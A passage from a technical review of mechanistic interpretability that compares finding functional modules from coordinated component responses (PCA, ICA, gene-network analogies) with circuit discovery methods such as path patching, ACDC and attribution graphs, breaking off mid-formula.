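# Functional modules found from the coordinated responses of a neural network's components, compared with circuit discovery

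## Two definitions of structure inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't design these computations, which depend on millions or billions of numbers set by training. Researchers therefore have to look for structure in the trained network, and they define that structure in at least two ways. A functional module is a group of parts that respond together as the data change. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that produce a specific behaviour the researcher has chosen to study, such as closing an open bracket.

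### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each text.

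The model has two main types of component. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, each containing many neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Components communicate through a common channel, the residual stream, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the vectors that first encode the tokens and all the component outputs so far.

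Because outputs add up, a researcher can remove one component and see how the predictions change. This is called ablation. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of sentences, which keeps what those sentences have in common and removes what differs between them.

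Correlation and principal component analysis (PCA) come up often. The correlation between two quantities measures how closely they rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. PCA finds the weighted combination of a table's columns that captures the most variation, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each combination is a principal component, and its weights are called loadings. If ten columns rise and fall together, a single principal component with ten similar loadings can represent them all.

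### Modules: parts that respond together

*Embryology of a Language Model* (George Wang, Baker and colleagues, August 2025) compares the two definitions. It studies a very small transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. It defines structure as "coherent patterns of variation" in how the model's components respond to different kinds of text.

To find this kind of structure, a researcher measures how each component responds to a set of data patterns and records the results in a response matrix, with one row per data pattern or prediction and one column per component. Columns that vary together point to a module. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method that George Wang and colleagues extended, runs PCA on this matrix. It treats the component loadings on each principal component as structure in the model, and the highest-scoring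 rows as the corresponding pattern in the text. It measures response by susceptibility, which is roughly how sensitive a component is to a small shift in the data. The definition would also work with other measures, including plain activations.

The functional-module approach is modelled on genomics. Biologists can measure the activity, or expression level, of thousands of genes at once. They do this under many conditions, such as exposure to a drug, and group genes whose expression consistently rises and falls together into modules. *WGCNA* (2008), by Langfelder and Horvath, describes software for finding these modules. It computes the correlation between every pair of genes across the samples and raises its absolute value to a power, so that strong correlations count for much more than weak ones. With a power of 6, for instance, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.0007.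 A clustering algorithm then builds a tree from these connection strengths, and the branches of the tree are the modules. The user supplies no gene sets beforehand. The first principal component of each module summarises its typical behaviour.

By default, that software treats two genes as closely connected if their expression levels move in exactly opposite directions, but the user can choose a signed version that connects only genes whose levels move in the same direction. The same choice matters for language models, which contain components that raise the probability of a word and others that lower it. An analyst has to decide whether a pair with opposite effects belongs in one module or two.

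Biologists call the inference from shared response to shared function "guilt by association", and they disagree about how widely it holds. Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005), in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, tested it on a large and varied body of expression data and supported it. Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks*, found that a very small number of interactions contained most of the functional information and revealed little about the rest of the network. If the same is true of neural networks, a method could recover one or two well-known mechanisms accurately and still give unreliable groups everywhere else.

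### Circuits: parts that produce a behaviour

The circuit definition treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are components, or finer units such as learned features, and its edges are the routes information takes between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual workflow in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They then decide how finely to divide the model into nodes. Finally, they remove whatever the behaviour does not depend on, checking the metric after each removal, until a sparse subgraph remains.

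The standard check on the result is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty baseline. Kevin Wang and colleagues added two further demands. A circuit should be complete, containing all the nodes the model uses for the task, and minimal, containing no irrelevant ones.

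### Where the definitions part

Researchers must choose a behaviour before looking for a circuit, and a list of components and a collection of data patterns before looking for modules. Baker and colleagues assemble their data patterns from sources such as computer code and legal text. The choice for modules is broader, but it still limits what researchers can find. For example, a group of heads that only matters for chess notation will not show up in a response matrix built from recipes.

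Circuit discovery also assumes that the model handles every example of the chosen behaviour in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on a task of remembering which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks evidently use different mechanisms. The researchers then mixed the two datasets half and half and ran circuit discovery once. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the separate circuits, so the faithfulness score did not reveal the mixture. They also compared pairs of variants of the same task that differed only in wording, complexity or subject matter, and circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs.

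To fix this, they borrow from the other approach. They first group the examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then look for a circuit in each group. The resulting groups contain inputs, whereas a module is a group of components. Still, the method shows that pattern-finding and circuit-finding can work in sequence.

The two approaches also return different objects. A module, unlike a circuit, has no arrows showing which components influence which, and this is important information to lose. *Inferring cellular networks* (Markowetz and Spang, 2007) gives the example of three genes, X, Y and Z, with strongly correlated expression. X may drive Y, which drives Z; Y may drive both X and Z; or an unmeasured fourth gene may drive all three. Correlations alone cannot distinguish these cases, but perturbing Y can. Only Z changes in the first case, both X and Z change in the second, and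 neither changes in the third. The same difficulty arises with attention heads. Two heads may rise and fall together because one feeds the other, or because both read the same information from an earlier layer and never interact.

The groups need not match the wiring either. Neuroscientists distinguish anatomical connectivity (physical links) from functional connectivity (coordinated behaviour), and Shalizi, Camperi and Klinkner point out in *Discovering Functional Communities in Dynamical Networks* that the two don't correspond neatly. Their extreme case is a mathematical system in which every unit connects to every other. Its wiring contains only one trivial group, yet under some conditions the units split into many groups, each of which behaves in a coordinated way. Nerve circuits that generate rhythms can also regroup depending on the rhythm, while their anatomy stays constant. By the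 same reasoning, a trained transformer's modules may depend on which texts the researcher feeds it, even though its weights are fixed.

Some structure in the response-based sense may not correspond to any small circuit. George Wang and colleagues found that the most prominent pattern runs across all 16 heads, and that another, related to counting spaces, does not obviously belong to any small subset of them. A search that prunes the network until a sparse subgraph remains is poorly suited to finding either pattern.

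In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, Erik Jenner argues that a researcher who cannot understand a whole network can either explain part of it fully or describe all of it coarsely. He compares the first option to reading one chapter of a book, which gives the exact text of that chapter but leaves the rest unknown. The second is like reading a summary, which narrows down what the whole book could say without giving the exact wording of any sentence. In mathematical terms, the chapter is a subset and the summary is a quotient, the result of treating many distinct elements as equivalent.

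Circuits fit the subset definition well. The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, contains 26 attention heads and accounts for most of one narrow skill, choosing the right name to end a sentence. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods of circuit discovery explain how a model produces one particular token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to explain. Modules are closer to the quotient definition but don't fully meet it. Jenner's coarse description has parts "that interact in simple ways", and a list of components that vary together leaves out how the groups interact. Jenner presents the distinction between subsets and quotients as an intuition, not a formal result, and some cases don't fit it neatly. For example, one research project reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition so thoroughly that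 the explained part was nearly the whole network.

Finally, circuits and modules require different evidence. A proposed circuit is a claim about cause, so researchers test it by intervention. Passing these tests is strong evidence for a circuit but does not prove that it is unique, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can pass the same tests. A proposed module is at first a weaker claim, that a pattern of shared variation is real, and it needs to be checked against chance and fresh data. Langfelder and Horvath warn that a gene module may reflect a true biological pathway or merely contaminated tissue, and they treat their method's output as hypotheses to confirm with independent data or designed experiments. Susceptibilities are somewhat stronger evidence than gene correlations because they come from small changes to the model's weights,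 which are a kind of perturbation, but they still do not show which component feeds which.

A module can look familiar without explaining how the network works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), every method produced results strikingly similar to those from real brains, but none showed how the chip works.

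### The claim that they complement each other

George Wang and colleagues expect the response-based approach and circuit analysis to be complementary. In their example, researchers who have found the space-counting structure from response patterns could then target it for mechanistic analysis. Jenner had already argued on general grounds that coarse and detailed methods work better together, because researchers who know the modules can choose which parts to study closely and divide up the work.

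This is plausible, but in 2025 it was an expectation. The differences between the methods do not establish it, since two methods can differ either because each detects something the other misses or because one of them is mostly picking up noise.

Agreement with known structure is the easiest evidence to get. If ablation has already identified the heads behind some behaviour, a method that groups components using a response matrix built without that knowledge should put those heads together, and should do so again in models trained from different random starting points. Failure would cast serious doubt on the method, but success shows only that it can find what people had already found, probably in the cases where the signal is strongest.

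It would be stronger evidence if someone found a module that nobody was looking for, used it to choose a behaviour to study, and traced a circuit for that behaviour that passed the usual tests of faithfulness. The number of modules that failed to lead to a circuit would also matter, because a few successes picked from hundreds of candidate groups would be weak evidence.

The hardest test of a module is whether it correctly predicts the effects of an intervention. If a module's components respond together on closing brackets, ablating them, or changing the training data that the module depends on, should change how the model handles brackets more than how it handles other text. It should also affect brackets more than the same intervention on an equally large random group of components. If intervening on the random group does as much damage, the module's components may still vary together,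 but we have learned nothing from their grouping about how the model closes brackets.

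## A circuit traced by hand and what it leaves undetermined

The standard example of a circuit in a language model is the one Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue it with "Mary", the indirect object. The likely wrong answer is "John", the subject.

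They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured the model's preference by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and a logit difference of d means one token is e^d times as likely as another. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

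One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this and, if so, which of its 144 attention heads it uses.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The main tool was patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies a component's output from one run into the other, and lets the later layers recompute. If the prediction changes, the component's output mattered, but this doesn't show how, since a head can affect the prediction directly or through other heads.

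Kevin Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the direct route from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver. They paired each sentence with another from the same template that had three unrelated names, and so no right answer. Then they:

1. ran the model on both sentences and saved every head's output;
2. ran the original sentence again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sender, which got its output from the other sentence;
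3. recorded what the receiver would compute in this mixed run;
4. ran the original sentence one last time with the recorded value inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

The resulting fall in logit difference measures how much the direct route matters. MLP blocks recompute their outputs in the mixed run, so a route that passes only through them still counts as direct.

The researchers started at the output and worked back. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the answer. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to "Mary", and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

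The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches keys from earlier positions. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four more heads, and disrupting these heads' influence made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Tracing back another step led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

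| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record at the second "John" to signal a repetition |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry these signals to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
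| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the name movers' work when those are missing |

The researchers then used activation patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. With sentences that changed the name, its position or both, they separated two signals, roughly "avoid this name" and "avoid this place in the sentence". The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

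The negative name movers attend to the same word as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, so they pose the same grouping problem as genes whose expression moves in opposite directions.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and one of the negative name movers now even increased the difference instead of reducing it. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

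The name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer, but someone who judged heads by ablation alone would have concluded that they hardly matter. Ablating a backup head in the intact model would also be misleading, because the head makes its main contribution only after the name movers are ablated. Response patterns might help here. Before any ablation, four of the eight backup heads attended to names much as the name movers do, so a method that groups heads by behaviour could detect the resemblance without removing anything.

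The backup heads also make the circuit's faithfulness score less impressive. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which the researchers report as 87% of its performance. But a smaller circuit, with no backup or negative heads, did about equally well, so the score did not distinguish between the two circuits.

The completeness test, which is harder, removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the whole effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

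The circuit yielded a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of "John". The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

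### Discovery as an algorithm

Tracing a circuit this way takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the pruning step. ACDC starts with the full graph of components and connections, and visits the components from the output back to the input. For each incoming connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, one that does not elicit the behaviour, and measures how far the predictions move from the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. ACDC permanently removes the connection if cutting it increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ.

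One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. It missed the negative name movers when the researchers scored it by logit difference, and found them under KL divergence only with very small thresholds. In one case, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. Greedy algorithms run this risk because, if two connections can do the same job, the first one tested looks dispensable and is removed, which makes the other look essential.

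ACDC is also slow, because every test needs another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with a linear approximation. If L is the metric and e the value passing along a connection, the effect of corrupting that connection is roughly

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every connection at once, and the researcher keeps the top k.

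The approximation is poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, the scores correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them about twofold. Still, the method recovered hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest using it to discard most connections with little computation, then running ACDC on the rest. They also point out that hand-traced circuits are an imperfect standard for judging such methods.

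### Benchmarks and attribution graphs

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, rather than by how closely they match a circuit traced by hand. It covers four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. One of the two scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

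On IOI in GPT-2 small, methods have little room left to improve. Random circuits score 0.75 (lower is better), attribution patching 0.03 and the best entries to the shared task 0.02. But no method is best on every task and model. One strong entry, which filtered out connections that help on one sample of a task and hurt on another, scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09.

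The other recent development is the attribution graph, from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Its nodes are mostly learned features rather than whole heads or MLP blocks. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to imitate the blocks using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects every later feature and the output.

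This works because researchers freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values for that prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of the contributions from its incoming edges, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%.

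Attribution graphs give finer detail than ACDC, but each describes a single prompt, and because they freeze attention, they don't explain why a head attended to the positions it did. People also still do much of the interpretation. In the vision-language work, for example, experts derived the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this manual effort by clustering features into labelled groups, which makes the method a little more like module-finding.

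*DifFRACT* (2026) tests image-generation models by comparing features chosen for their causal links in an attribution graph with features chosen because they were active together. The researchers intervened on sets of each kind to try to correct a model's colour prior, its expectation about what colour an object should be. The graph-based sets corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often. Neither kind was precise, however, and on one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph-based sets still destroyed a third of the objects.

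### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues, finds that different ACDC circuits for two kinds of input can be very poor evidence that the model handles those inputs differently.

In the main task, the model must copy a target word. The prompt contains five random words, the target, ten distractors and then the same five words again. Models solve this with the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independent samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

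At first the circuits seemed specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger and transferred better. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words, while common-word circuits scored 71.7% on rare ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this reflected different computations by adding the connections found in only one band to those that appeared in all five conditions. If the added connections performed a computation specific to that band, they should improve accuracy on that band but not on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Across all five models, this percentage ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding an equal number of random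 connections had almost no effect.

The researchers call this phantom specialization: the circuits differ in structure, but there is no reliable sign that they compute different things. Several other results support it:

- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.
- In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band, yet these circuits worked equally well on one another's test data.
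- In the four larger models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the final position with one from a prompt in another band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

A null result like this is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after the other, it had to recall a memorised pairing. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

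The main analyses were also repeated on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Band-specific connections again transferred well, at 94–99%, but rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the lopsided transfer mostly reversed. The larger rare-word circuits and the original direction of the lopsided transfer therefore seem specific to the copying task.

On the copying task, band-specific connections did help their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method, because it vanished when they set the ablated values to zero. For the three largest models, this evidence is weak, because their accuracy with zeroed values was close to zero, which left hardly any advantage to detect. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains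 possible. ACDC also makes one decision per connection for the whole prompt, so the study could miss differences in where in the prompt a connection matters.

### Why the level of evaluation matters

Most earlier studies would have missed this because of how they test circuits. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and either connection is enough for the task. One run of ACDC keeps A→B and another keeps A→C. Edge-level evaluation restores only the connection each run selected, so it tests two different circuits and shows that both work. The more common source-level evaluation restores every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, so it restores both A→B and A→C each time and tests the same set of connections for both runs.

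Source-level evaluation also overstates the accuracy of incomplete circuits. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. The extra 0.85 came from connections that ACDC had not selected.

A single extracted circuit is therefore better treated as one of several that would work than as the mechanism. The study does not show that the model runs several independent pathways, since showing that would require ablating multiple circuits together. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are more direct evidence of this redundancy. Some structural differences between circuits do reflect differences in function, since the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for variants of one task often failed to transfer. Identifying these differences requires testing whether the circuits transfer, because comparing their lists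 of connections is not enough.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing every circuit on every condition before claiming that the mechanisms differ, and using edge-level scores as the main measure of faithfulness. They advise extracting at least three circuits per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections selected in most runs. They also recommend that studies pooling several models report each one separately, since in their data two structural measures had a correlation of 0.96 across all models but only 0.01 on average within a model. Following this advice takes a lot of compute, as their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

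The choice of heads in a circuit seems to be more stable than the choice of connections. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were in the core common to every condition. A module is a list of components, so it is reasonable to compare it with the heads that recur across many extracted circuits. Comparing it with the exact connections from one run of ACDC would penalise the module for arbitrary choices made in that run.

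### Networks trained to be modular

Another way to make circuits easier to find is to change the network. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests a training method that places neurons in an imaginary space, penalises long connections and swaps neurons to shorten them. Nainani trained a small perceptron to classify handwritten digits and looked for a circuit that detects circles, such as those that distinguish an 8 from a 3.

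The circuit from the modular network was much sparser than the one from an ordinary dense network (0.986 against 0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) and matched its own network's output far more closely. The search was only slightly faster, taking 93.8 seconds against 95.4. A plain penalty on large weights, with no spatial layout, produced much of the same improvement and gave a sparsity of 0.955. On a second task, detecting straight lines, the circuit obtained with this simpler penalty matched its network's output about as well as the circuit from the full method did. Sparsity may therefore explain more of the benefit than modularity.

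The result has little bearing on ordinary language models, which are far larger and train without a penalty on connection length. It shows that a network built to have modules can have tidy circuits, but Nainani did not test whether modules found in an ordinary network would help researchers search it for circuits.

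## Neurons that activate together

The simplest response to measure is activation. A researcher runs the model on many texts, records every neuron's activation at every token, and looks for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Each text needs only one forward pass. The best-known method for this comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to find coordinated activity in brain scans.

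### Independent component analysis

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tracks blood oxygen in each, which rises when nearby cells are active. A voxel's signal usually mixes the activity of several brain networks. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to undo the mixing. Its model is

X = AS.

X is the table of measurements, with one row per voxel and one column per moment. S holds the hidden source signals, one per row. The mixing matrix A holds the weight of each source in each voxel, so a voxel whose row in A is (0.9, 0.1) has a signal equal to 0.9 times the first source plus 0.1 times the second. The scanner measures only X, and ICA estimates both A and S by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

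A common algorithm, FastICA, does this in five steps:

1. Subtract each row's average.
2. Whiten the data: use PCA to turn the rows into uncorrelated combinations, and rescale each to a variance of 1.
3. Find the direction in the whitened data along which the values look least like a bell curve. Adding independent signals together makes the total more bell-shaped, so the least bell-shaped combination is probably a single source.
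4. Repeat for the next source, keeping each direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
5. Undo the whitening to recover A.

Each column of A gives one source's weight in every voxel, so researchers can plot it as a map of the brain. They discard voxels with weights below a threshold and call the rest a functional network. The analyst chooses both the threshold and the number of sources, so the number of networks is not a finding about the brain.

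To apply ICA to a language model, researchers replace voxels with neurons and moments with tokens. Some use spatial ICA, a variant that assumes the maps, rather than the signals over time, are independent of one another. They transpose the table, so the maps are in S instead of A.

### Functional networks in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied FastICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B. The input texts were news stories, encyclopedia entries, maths problems and code. Their "neurons" are the numbers that each MLP block adds to the residual stream, a total of 9,216 in GPT-2. Interpretability researchers usually use the word for the hidden units inside the block.

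The researchers pooled 100 texts from each dataset to get ten template networks. They then ran ICA separately on 100 further texts from each dataset and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons found in either one, so two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share at least 11. The researchers chose this cutoff partly because networks that pass it look alike to the eye.

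Across the four datasets, GPT-2 produced a total of 2,716 matches, Qwen 648 and ChatGLM3 only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per short text are too few to reveal them. This may be right, but they did not test it. So far, the evidence for recurring networks is good for GPT-2, mixed for Qwen and almost absent for ChatGLM3.

To test whether the networks matter, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories by topic, which it did with 86.1% accuracy, and then switched off one network at a time. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without one network of 36 neurons and to 67.5% without one of 15. But it barely changed without another network of 15 neurons (84.8%) or without the largest, which had 72. Switching off any one of six of the ten networks lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

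Switching off all ten networks did far more damage than switching off many more neurons at random:

| Task for GPT-2 | Intact | Random 15% of neurons off | Ten networks off (under 2% of neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Sentiment | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrase detection | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Question answering (F1 score) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

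In the larger models, the effect was more drastic and harder to interpret. Qwen's accuracy on sentiment fell from 84.4% to zero. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. With a single network switched off, ChatGLM3 often responded to a request for a summary with repeated numbers, fragments of mixed Chinese and English, or nothing.

The random control doesn't account for the size of the neurons' outputs. Undoing the whitening restores each neuron's original scale, so neurons whose outputs vary widely tend to get large weights in A and pass the threshold. The networks may therefore partly be lists of the neurons with the largest outputs, and removing those would probably hurt the model however they were grouped. A better control would switch off the same number of neurons from outside the networks, chosen to have equally large outputs. The same bias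 could explain some of the recurrence in GPT-2, because a few neurons with very large outputs would appear in every decomposition.

Liu and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the networks and switching off the rest, with attention left intact. With ten networks (86 neurons), GPT-2 sorted news stories with 68.5% accuracy. With 128 networks (830 neurons, 9% of the total) it reached 84.6%, and with 512 networks (1,606 neurons, 17%) it matched the intact model. The researchers conclude that about 10% of neurons are enough for acceptable performance, although GPT-2 needed 23% to match the intact model on grammatical acceptability. These tests had no control that kept random neurons. They also provide little evidence about modules, because merging hundreds of networks into one set discards the grouping.

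### Pruning and fingerprints

The same problem affects a follow-up by the group, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025). Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. The researchers ran spatial ICA on the hidden units of each layer separately, 40 texts at a time with 128 networks per run, and kept any neuron that belonged to a network in any run. This time they first rescaled every neuron to the same variance, which should reduce the bias towards large outputs.

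Liu and colleagues compared the result with other pruning methods by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The most informative comparison is with FLAP, which scores each neuron by how much its activity fluctuates and ignores groups. With 20% of the Vicuna-7B model pruned and the same correction term added to both methods, perplexity rose from 11.3 in the intact model to 15.8 for ICA and 16.3 for FLAP. With 30% pruned, FLAP did better, at 21.5 against 24.1 for ICA. The three other methods did much worse than either. Knowing which neurons are active together therefore added little, if anything, to knowing how active each one is. The method also works layer by layer, so it cannot find networks that span layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ICA, as a linear method, may miss nonlinear dependencies between neurons.

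The group's third study, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), tests stability. Its purpose was to detect whether someone had secretly built a model from another developer's weights. The researchers extracted 64 networks from each of two models and averaged the activity of each network's neurons at every token of the same ten texts. They computed the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and used the highest correlation as the fingerprint score.

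LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Llemma, a LLaMA2 model trained further on roughly 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat version. But two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch on different data, scored only 0.30 and 0.21. The scores distinguished related from unrelated models less clearly when the models differed in size. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.38 with the unrelated LLaMA3-8B.

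Because the score is the best of 4,096 pairs, a high value shows that one network survived further training but doesn't show whether the other 63 did. A low value is more informative because it means that even the best pair matched poorly. Low scores between unrelated models are useful for detecting copied models, but they also suggest that these networks don't reflect how language models in general divide up their work. The same functional networks appear in different people's brains, so Liu and colleagues compare model families to separate species rather than to individuals of one species. The unrelated models differed in both training data and random starting points, so we can't tell from the study which of the two causes the mismatch.

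### Modules of neurons and texts

ICA lets a neuron belong to several networks, and the researcher must work out what each network does. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ULCMOD, which sorts neurons and texts into modules at the same time. Each module contains a set of neurons and the texts on which they are most active, and every neuron and text belongs to exactly one module. The texts indicate what the neurons do. The researcher supplies no categories, unlike in methods that select units by their response to one chosen kind of input, such as language.

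The method starts from a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each text. The researchers standardise each neuron's activations, drop the sign and average over the tokens in the text. For K modules with neuron sets Uₖ and text sets Sₖ, the method maximises the product of two quantities:

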